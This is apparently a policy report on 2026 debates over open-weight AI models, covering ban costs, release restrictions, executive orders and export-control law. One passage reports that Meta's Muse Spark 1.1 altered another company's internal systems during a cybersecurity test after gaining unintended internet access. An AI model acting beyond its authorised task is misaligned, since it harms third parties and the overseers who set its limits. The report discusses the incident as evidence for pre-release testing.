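The startup's bill rises by about half if an American open-weight model can take over the routine work, and nearly triples if only closed models can. The cost depends heavily on whether American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss are good enough for that work. If an American developer released a model as good as K3 at the same price, the startup could avoid any increase. The example leaves out the discount for text a model has already processed, which lowers bills for companies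 running agents, and assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for a task.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that under a ban "There’ll be hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The startup in the example would probably survive. If its total spending is $100,000 a month, the increase in the third row of the table would raise that by about 11 percent. If it used ten times as many tokens, its model bill would rise from $63,000 to about $176,000, which could well put it out of business. Doshi's prediction is plausible for companies that resell large amounts of cheap AI on thin margins, but he gave no evidence that there are hundreds of them.

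Most businesses spend far less. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the median company in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200. The example startup's spending would rise from $315 per employee to $879.

Some companies would also lose work that they could not recover by paying for another model. Harvey's training changed K3's weights, so Harvey would have to repeat the training on another model, and the result might not be as good. Harvey reported that its version of K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

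### How open weights affect prices and dependence

The developer of a closed model sets its price, limited only by competition from other models. When a developer publishes weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model. Customers can move to a cheaper host without retesting their products on a new model, so hosts have to keep their prices close to the cost of running the model. Hosts also have no training costs to recover. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in 2026.

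Competition is weaker when the licence restricts hosting. Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. The hosts would presumably pass some of that charge on to customers. Prices for open models can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, according to Mozilla. A customer could respond by finding another host for the published weights, which is not possible when the developer of a closed model raises its price.

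Open models might also force closed developers to charge less, but the evidence is mixed. The Stochastic Parrot found no measurable change in the price gap over three and a half years. Ramp's summer data showed no drop in customer spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. The data did show a limit to what customers would pay for quality, since Fable 5 accounted for just 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

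Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have saved customers $25 billion in 2025. The figure is a poor estimate of a ban's cost because it counts savings that customers had not made and includes open models from every country.

Open weights also protect a company from losing access to a model it depends on. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A business running its own copy of K3 would have been unaffected. Senators including Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers who fear such interruptions will hedge by adopting Chinese models, Fortune (2026) reports. A ban would deny American customers one way to protect themselves from the same interruptions.

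### The comparison with electric vehicles

The United States charges a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls the tariff a de facto ban and argues that it raised prices, reduced choice and innovation at home, and helped Chinese companies dominate foreign markets. It predicts similar results from a ban on Chinese models, but gives no figures for the tariff's effects.

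The comparison is right about who pays, since in both cases American buyers give up a cheaper product and American producers face less competition. The tariff doubles the cost of importing a car, while the startup in the example could pay 5.6 times as much for its routine work.

Banning a model is more like putting a tariff on steel than on family cars, because businesses use models to make other products. A steel tariff raises costs for every American manufacturer that uses steel. A driver who pays more for a car is worse off, but a software company that pays more for a model also has to compete with foreign companies that still use the cheap one. On this point, the case against banning models is stronger than the case against the car tariffs.

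Defenders of the tariffs can point to factories and jobs that would be hard to rebuild, and to the danger of a rival controlling an industry that matters in wartime. The jobs argument applies poorly to open-weight models because their developers employ few people. The concern about control is still relevant, though a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it even if China stops exporting models.

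### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in his post about K3, meaning that they slow progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. He also warned that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

The first claim depends on how long a company can sell a model before a free one matches it. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and then earns $400 million a month above running costs until a free model catches up. It needs five months to recover its money. If the free model arrives after six months, the company profits by $400 million, but if it arrives after four, the company loses $400 million. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.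 Investors who expect closed models' lead to shrink will put up less money.

Stout, writing for the law and economics site Truth on the Market, replies that parts of the model market are becoming a commodity as competing products grow more alike. The state does not have to supply a commodity, since private companies can do so, as they do with open-source software. Linux became the basis for Android and much of the cloud business while profits moved to other products. He adds that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

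Stout is persuasive about communism but less so about investment. A frontier model can be very valuable to its users and still earn its developer too little to cover the training costs. Governments grant drug patents to address the same problem. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because programmers could improve it gradually, whereas a frontier model needs a huge investment before anyone can use it. Chip and cloud companies might pay for open models to increase demand for their own products, but it is unclear whether they would spend as much as the closed laboratories do.

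So far, investors have not been discouraged. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, though that was before K3. Kharazian's later figures show that business spending on tokens grew only 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic in October. He expects cheaper competitors to push prices down further, so Ball may still be right.

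His argument would still be a poor basis for banning only Chinese models. An American open-weight model as good as K3 would reduce a closed developer's profits just as much, yet the administration wants American companies to publish more weights. Also, not everyone considers slower frontier investment harmful. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier development, and Anthropic joined them.

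Stout finds the complaint more plausible as a trade case about dumping, in which a state-backed company sells below cost to damage a foreign industry. He doubts that a laboratory giving away weights could ever raise prices enough to recover its losses, which is the usual test for predatory pricing. But that test comes from antitrust law, and American anti-dumping law does not require it. A Chinese developer could also try to recover its losses by publishing this year's model free and selling only closed access to the next. Stout is right that a government making this complaint should have to show underpricing and injury, which no official did in the dispute over K3.

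### The value of a domestic supply

Dependence on China is a better argument for restricting Chinese models in particular. Sequoia Capital points out that companies use each new Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model as a base for their own models and as a source of training data. It says that if Beijing or the developers stopped those releases, existing American products would keep working but fall behind.

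A domestic supply would remove that risk, but the United States has struggled to build one. Hugging Face found that a Chinese laboratory had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026, according to Nolan. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) reports that American startups are racing to build alternatives despite a lack of interest from venture capitalists. In theory, a ban would help them by removing their strongest competitors, much as a tariff protects a young industry.

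The startups that build on open models also want American alternatives, but they want to keep using Chinese models until those are available. A ban would impose costs immediately, while a new American model might take a year or more to arrive. Many customers would spend that year with OpenAI or Anthropic and might never come back. The government could support American open models more directly by buying them or paying for computing power, as Ramaswamy and Perault propose. Taxpayers would then bear the cost instead of the startups, and American developers would still have to match Chinese quality to win customers.

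### The charge against the closed laboratories

Doshi said a ban would be "great for Anthropic" because startups would have to spend their money there. Stout writes that a ban would give a few American companies a legally protected advantage. CEPA describes the reported White House proposal as aimed at protecting American firms from being out-competed. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web, and the public case against Moonshot was about theft.

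The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban, and OpenAI soon signed the July letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that refused. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's position after Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, criticised the company. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He agreed with much of the letter, including its claim that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

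Techdirt criticises his position as opposing a ban while wanting the government to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible", mainly through his proposed crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The article argues that testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer trained it, so the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. It also warns that mandatory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford.

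None of Amodei's proposals would have the immediate effect of a ban, because an American company could keep running the copy of K3 it already has. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a successful crackdown on it could leave American companies with much weaker open models in the future, as Techdirt fears. But those models will keep improving if Nathan Lambert is right that distillation contributes relatively little. Techdirt also thinks the distillation claims about K3 are exaggerated, which weakens its argument that stopping distillation would amount to a ban.

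The article also omits Amodei's main reason for the crackdown. He worries that distillation lets an authoritarian government come within months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips, and safety tests on published models would not address that risk. This reason is separate from profit, though it may not justify the harm to competition.

Anthropic's motive does not affect the strength of Amodei's argument that attackers would ignore a ban on American businesses. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim. Anthropic's count of 24,000 fraudulent accounts comes from its own records, so its interest in weakening Moonshot is a good reason to want independent confirmation. The British and American government tests of K3 call for less caution, since neither institute sells a competing model.

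The same caution should apply to the case for open models. Nvidia, which led the July letter with Microsoft, sells chips to the companies that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. A month after the letter, Microsoft was in talks with Moonshot about hosting K3. Palantir sells software that runs on other companies' models, so cheaper models could raise its profits. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia both published essays in favour of open models, and both have invested in Harvey, whose newest product is built on K3. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, the sources of the best adoption figures, earn money when customers use many models instead of one.

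## Restricting releases by American developers who comply with safeguards

A release restriction takes effect before anyone outside the developer has a copy of the model, but critics object that attackers will get a similar one from somebody else. Suppose Congress made American developers obtain approval before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Meta would have to obey, but American law could not stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing weights in China. If Moonshot released a similarly capable model a few months later, the restriction would have delayed attackers by only those few months. Businesses that wanted an open model would have moved to Moonshot's, which American testers might have examined less thoroughly or not at all.

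On this view, the rule shifts a release from a developer that cooperates with safety testing to one that doesn't. David Sacks seemed to make a similar point about K3 in July. The argument depends on its assumptions about how soon the foreign model arrives, what attackers lose by waiting for it, and which models users switch to.

### The reach of American law

A rule about publishing would bind Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but none of their Chinese competitors. Congress could instead, as Mark MacCarthy proposes, require every model on American download sites and clouds to pass the same tests. A business could not escape this rule by switching to an untested K3, because Hugging Face and Amazon could not offer it, but an attacker abroad could still download K3 from ModelScope. The rule would therefore address the complaint about displaced users much better than the complaint about attackers.

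The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips and Anthropic's defences against distillation could both make foreign equivalents arrive later by slowing the training of the next Chinese models. If they do, restricting American releases would delay access to comparable open-weight models for longer than it would have in July. Beijing could extend that delay much further by keeping China's most capable models within the country.

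### How far foreign open models trail

Nathan Lambert's estimate of three to five months and thezvi's of six were judgements by people who follow the models closely, while Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is an average. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing the gap in ability between China and the United States.

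The usual way to measure such a lag is to pick a level of performance on a set of tests, count the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one, and average the results over many levels. This method can make the lag look shorter than it is, because a test that the best models have nearly solved cannot show how far ahead they are, and because developers sometimes tune their models to well-known tests.

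An average over general tests may also be a poor measure of a particular danger. K3 came second on one general index but did much worse than the strongest American models in hacking tests by the British and American governments, so its lag in hacking was probably longer than four months. In biology, OpenAI's 2025 tests suggested a smaller gap.

All these estimates compare foreign open models with the best American closed ones, which their developers mostly have no plans to publish. A release restriction would apply to the models American developers want to publish, which have usually been weaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, was worse at hacking than its closed o3, and Chinese laboratories had the most capable open models for almost all of 2026. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claimed the lead only among American open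 models. Restricting a model like that may not make attackers wait four months for a foreign equivalent, because a better one may already be available to download.

The displacement argument is therefore strongest against restricting the releases American developers have made so far. It would be much weaker if Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of its best model, and that release would also add the most danger.

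### What a delay is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the lag matters. An American developer has finished a model that can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and wants to publish its weights. It has warned the software's supplier, so work on a defence begins at once, but hospitals will need six months to install it. If the developer publishes immediately, attackers will have the model for six months before the hospitals are protected.

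A rule that makes the developer wait shortens this period of exposure by whichever is shortest: the time the defence takes, the length of the wait, or the time until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model. In the table, the foreign model arrives after either three or eighteen months.

| Foreign equivalent arrives after | American developer waits | Months hospitals are exposed | Months with neither model available | Months with only the foreign model available |
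|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 18 months | 0 months | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 18 months | 18 months | 0 | 18 | 0 |

If an equivalent foreign model is three months away, the rule still halves the exposure, so the delay does some good. But extending the wait from three months to six protects no more hospitals. The critics are right about displacement during those extra three months, when anyone who wants an open model of this quality has to use the foreign one. If the foreign model is eighteen months away, a six-month wait removes all the exposure, and another year of waiting would only deprive users of a model. A sensible rule would end the wait when the defence is in place or a comparable foreign model appears, whichever comes first.

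The example depends on the hospitals starting work before publication. If the supplier learned of the flaw only when the weights came out, a three-month delay would postpone the six dangerous months without shortening them. The delay helps only if the developer or the government gives defenders early access, or at least a warning.

It also assumes that attackers have no other source. Some criminals already reach closed models through unauthorised resellers, according to the NCSC. If one of those models could exploit the same flaw, the wait would protect hospitals only from attackers who could not find a reseller.

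Some defences take much longer than six months. Suppose the danger is a virus and a vaccine takes five years to develop and distribute. If a foreign developer released an equivalent model after three months, restricting the American one could delay the danger for at most 3 of those 60 months, or 5 percent. If the foreign release came after eighteen months, the limit would be 30 percent. Even a short delay would be valuable, because an attack with a virus could kill so many people. But delay is a poor main defence where protection takes years, unless foreign developers hold back too.

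### Whether foreign models build on American ones

How soon a foreign equivalent arrives may depend on what American developers publish. A Chinese company can download an American model, fine-tune it, and publish the result. It can also distill the model on its own machines, where the American developer cannot ban its accounts or hide the reasoning text. If the American model were well ahead of anything in China, publishing it would close most of the gap almost at once.

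Past lags might then poorly predict lags under a restriction, because foreign developers achieved them while American companies were publishing weights. In the hospital example, suppose the foreign developer needs five months rather than three when it has no American model to study. A six-month wait would then leave hospitals exposed for one month instead of three.

In 2026, however, much of the borrowing of open weights was by American companies, such as Harvey, building on Chinese models. A Chinese developer has little to learn from an American open model weaker than its own. The administration complained that Moonshot had copied Fable, a closed model, and a rule about publishing weights would not have prevented such copying.

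### The last chance to stop a release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that doesn't yet know how dangerous a model is has good reason to test it first. That reason is weaker when an equivalent model will soon be available, because attackers would then have the same ability anyway. In the hospital example, mistakenly permitting publication gives attackers that ability three months early in one case and eighteen months early in the other.

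Developers can't recall model weights once they publish them, which is a reason to check a model before release. That check can be short, and irreversibility doesn't justify leaving a developer without an answer for a year. Developers that already test their models would lose little from a testing requirement, apart from the time an outside tester needs, but a flat prohibition would stop them from releasing the model at all.

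### Where displaced users would go

Critics of such restrictions assume that people who cannot get an American open model will choose a less carefully tested foreign one. There is some evidence that foreign models are less carefully tested. OpenAI ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss before publishing it, whereas Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary review. But some foreign models are tested too. Z.AI had outside partners examine GLM-5.3 before releasing it, and British and American government testers examined K3 before its weights were public.

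Some users would not choose a foreign model. A company that wants an American provider for sensitive work, as DoorDash does, could pay for a closed model if no suitable American open model existed. Many others already use Chinese models, so restricting American releases would not push them to foreign ones, but it would hurt them by delaying the American alternative that many startups want. A long or unpredictable approval process might also lead some American developers to stop making open models.

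The displacement argument is therefore a good reason to reject a long restriction on an American model that adds little to what foreign developers have published, but a much weaker reason to reject a month of testing, especially for a model ahead of the foreign ones.

### The June order and two interventions

If publication is a government's last chance to act, reviewers should look most closely at models whose weights are about to be published. In 2026, federal officials focused on closed models instead.

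According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, though at least one news report says 3 June. The order told agencies to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use that process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

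The access would last up to 30 days and end when the developer released the model to other trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days. The White House dropped that draft two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation.

The order set its threshold by cyberattack ability alone, which leaves out the biological risks that are Dario Amodei's main worry about open weights. It did not distinguish between open and closed models, and it stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had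 no veto and that developers kept control of when to release. The firm warned clients that the voluntary provisions might later appear in procurement standards and contracts.

On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export directive that led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The department relied on export controls rather than the new order, which showed that the government had another way to stop a model. Whether using a model on a company's own servers legally counts as an export is a separate question.

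On 26 June OpenAI also restricted a release, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to make the model generally available that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials were deciding in secret, and without clear authority from Congress, which models could be released.

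As worded, the June order allowed OpenAI to refuse the request. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best models offline, and a cautious developer would no longer have relied on WilmerHale's description of the framework as having no veto.

These interventions were possible because the companies ran the models on their own servers and could widen or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same before it publishes the weights. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3, and an American developer could hold a similar preview while officials tested its model.

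### The August framework and its exemption for open models

The White House went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

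The framework contains a promise not to restrict open models after their release. Officials could have kept that promise and still reviewed open models before release, but they gave up that review too by defining covered models to include only closed ones.

The text is secret, so people outside the government have had to infer the reasons for the exemption. Lobbying probably played a part. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association in response to threats against Chinese open models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump in the week before the August meeting. The timing suggests that Huang may have asked for the exemption, but doesn't prove it.

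Concern about competition is another likely reason officials left out open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials seemed to worry more about a few closed developers dominating AI than about Chinese competitors. Including open models would also have been difficult in practice. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relies on cooperation with developers. If officials had included open models, most of those they actually reviewed would have been American, which is the problem described in the displacement argument.

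The exemption also puts American developers at a disadvantage, since their closed models may wait a month for review while Chinese open models go straight to customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could give Chinese companies a "boost". But the exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the reviews.

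### MacCarthy's objection and Muse Spark

MacCarthy argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Meta began selling access to version 1.1, a closed model, on 9 July. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that version 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test, after a setup mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, let the model reach the internet. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for that plan to exempt 1.2 from a review that a closed model would face.

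People who defend the exemption often reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. They can, but the developer of a closed model has some chance of noticing. The Muse Spark incident suggests a better answer, because nobody had removed the model's safeguards or asked it to attack that company. The danger was an accident during authorised work. Most businesses that download a model will use it roughly as published, so a test for that kind of accident would help them even if criminals can remove every refusal.

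The incident is weaker evidence that a government review would have helped. Irregular's mistake gave the model a route to the internet, and an outside company had already tested the model for Meta. A government reviewer would have needed to notice what the model did and persuade Meta to fix it before release.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in August, as DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* notes, then published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. Officials could have reviewed it at its August launch if they judged it capable enough. Once Meta planned to publish the weights, the exemption seemed to cover the model, although its abilities were the same and anyone who downloaded it could now remove its safeguards.

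Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training, tested it under the company's own framework for severe risks and found it met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would follow. The announcement does not mention a government review. Meta's licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*), and these terms won't stop an attacker.

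K3 had been available for eleven weeks by then, so Muse Spark Open may have added little to what attackers could do. But it is much easier to run than K3. It has 816 billion weights, less than a third as many, and Meta says it fits on two Apple desktop computers. A less capable model can still increase the risk if people can run it at home, where no host can watch for abuse. Meta's own tests may have covered this risk, but an independent review before 15 October could have compared the two models while Meta still had time to withhold Muse Spark Open.

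### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

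The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

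The accord covers some developers of open-weight models because it applies to companies rather than to types of model. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI publish weights, and by signing, each has agreed to hire an auditor. Reflection AI, an American startup that MacCarthy lists as an open-model developer, did not sign, and neither did Moonshot.

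None of the dated commitments mentions open weights or requires an auditor to approve a model before its developer publishes it. An auditor could usefully examine how Meta decides to release weights. But an internal safety monitoring team cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, so for open models, testing before publication matters more than monitoring afterwards.

The task force may still take up the question. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed open-weight security as one of the task force's priorities. Daws also reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the task force's chair, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could require its members to test open models before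 release, but it would have no power over developers that did not join.

For now, the agreement sets a deadline for hiring auditors but not for finishing the audits. Meta could hire an auditor by the 31 December deadline and publish the weights of its next model on 1 January, before the auditor had examined anything.

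## What American law allows

Congress has passed no general law on open-weight models, so officials who wanted to restrict them in 2026 had to rely on powers meant for other purposes, such as controlling missile parts, imposing sanctions and regulating telecoms equipment. Most of those powers apply to imports, exports, payments or government purchases, and a free download from a public website may involve none of these.

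### Export controls and published files

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules do not restrict what an American company does at home with American staff, so an export control could not stop a startup in Ohio from running K3.

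The regulations also put software or technology outside BIS's control once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting a file on an open website is enough to make it public. K3 probably qualifies, because its licence limits who may sell access to the model rather than who may copy the files. A developer that forbade people to pass the weights on, perhaps for safety reasons, might lose the exclusion.

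The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the control list. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models whose training took 10^26 computer operations, including any later fine-tuning. It exempted published weights, so it would not have covered K3. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and formally removed it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so weights no longer have their own category.

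BIS could create a new category and narrow the exclusion for published files. It already controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. If it added dangerous model weights to those exceptions, an American developer would need a licence to post them, because people abroad could download them. Moonshot could still post weights in China. Hugging Face would presumably need a licence to send K3 abroad from American servers, but foreign users could get it from ModelScope, and Americans could still download it in the United States.

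Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models after they are published, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints. The November rule on remote access to chips targets one of them, since Chinese developers need the chips to train their next models.

### Licence letters and the dispute over hosted access

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter to Anthropic and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

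Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation covers only items "subject to" the export rules, which published weights are not, so BIS could not use it to stop Hugging Face from distributing K3. A letter to Meta before it published Muse Spark might have worked better, but it is unclear whether BIS could use a letter to prevent publication, which would itself have taken the weights outside the rules.

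The June letter was unusual because Anthropic was only answering questions on its own servers, not sending its models anywhere. Commerce treated this as an export, partly under the "deemed export" rule, which counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce's theory therefore depends on whether answering a customer's question "releases" the model.

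*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls that "a considerable stretch". A customer never sees Fable's weights or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power, though they sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

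Commerce's best reply may be that access gradually gives the technology away, because users can distill the model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, as the government's account of Moonshot implies. Even then, Commerce's argument supports action against someone who sends millions of questions through fraudulent accounts, but hardly supports cutting off a Canadian who asks ten a day.

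Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that the controlled item could be the model's answer. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and an answer might contain such information. An article in Just Security defends this view, arguing that a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This theory fits the law better, because a company clearly does give its customers the answers. However, it supports licences for particular kinds of answer, whereas the June letter covered two whole models and every foreign national.

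The theory about answers could also apply to open-weight models, because an answer that K3 generates for a foreign customer on an American cloud is not public, even though K3's weights are. The cloud company might then need to filter what it sends abroad. The theory would not apply to someone abroad who runs a saved copy, because they receive nothing from the United States.

A court may never settle the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If such letters are lawful, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to publish its weights, which a cautious government should not want to encourage.

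### The Entity List and a free download

Official guidance supports Stout's view that the Entity List restricts supplies to a listed developer but not downloads from it. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that American companies may still deal with a listed firm, although BIS treats any such transaction as a warning sign. In a separate notice, BIS says a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that person".

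After Commerce listed Huawei, BIS (2020) told Americans that they could still import its phones but would need a licence to send one back for repair. Similarly, if Commerce listed Moonshot, Microsoft could probably still pay for the right to host K3, since the export rules do not in themselves forbid bank transfers to listed firms. But Microsoft's engineers might need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished software or technology to help the model run.

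### Emergency powers and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is much broader. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* then lets the president regulate or prohibit the acquisition, transfer, import or use of property in which a foreign national has "any interest". Orders under the act bind everyone under American jurisdiction. Moonshot's rights under the K3 licence probably give it such an interest, so an order could in principle cover a business that runs K3 on its own machines.

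In 1988 Congress made an exception that may protect the download. It bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. In 1994 Congress extended it to every "format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. In *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc*, a case about rights to Iranian films, a federal appeals court read the exception as a limit on the president's authority, even for commercial dealings.

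Whether weights are informational materials is an open question. A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, and the statute's list is not exhaustive. But K3 is more like a machine than a book or film, because people run it to get work done rather than read or watch it. A judge who took that view could point out that the listed items all carry something for a person to see, hear or read.

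The closest precedent is the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because users' videos were informational materials. K3 does not carry other people's videos, so its defenders have a weaker case than TikTok's did, but they would still have a good chance of delaying a ban while the courts considered it.

Sanctions that stopped Americans from supplying Moonshot itself would raise fewer legal doubts. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and similar sanctions could stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to Moonshot. It is harder to predict whether the law would allow a ban on paying Moonshot for the right to host K3, because the exception also protects commercial imports.

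### Foreign technology in American supply chains

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, gives Commerce a power better suited to restricting Chinese models. The department can prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, if the technology poses an unacceptable security risk. Commerce counts China as an adversary. It used this authority to ban Kaspersky software in 2024, and the unpublished drafts of 2025 would apparently have applied it to Chinese open-weight models.

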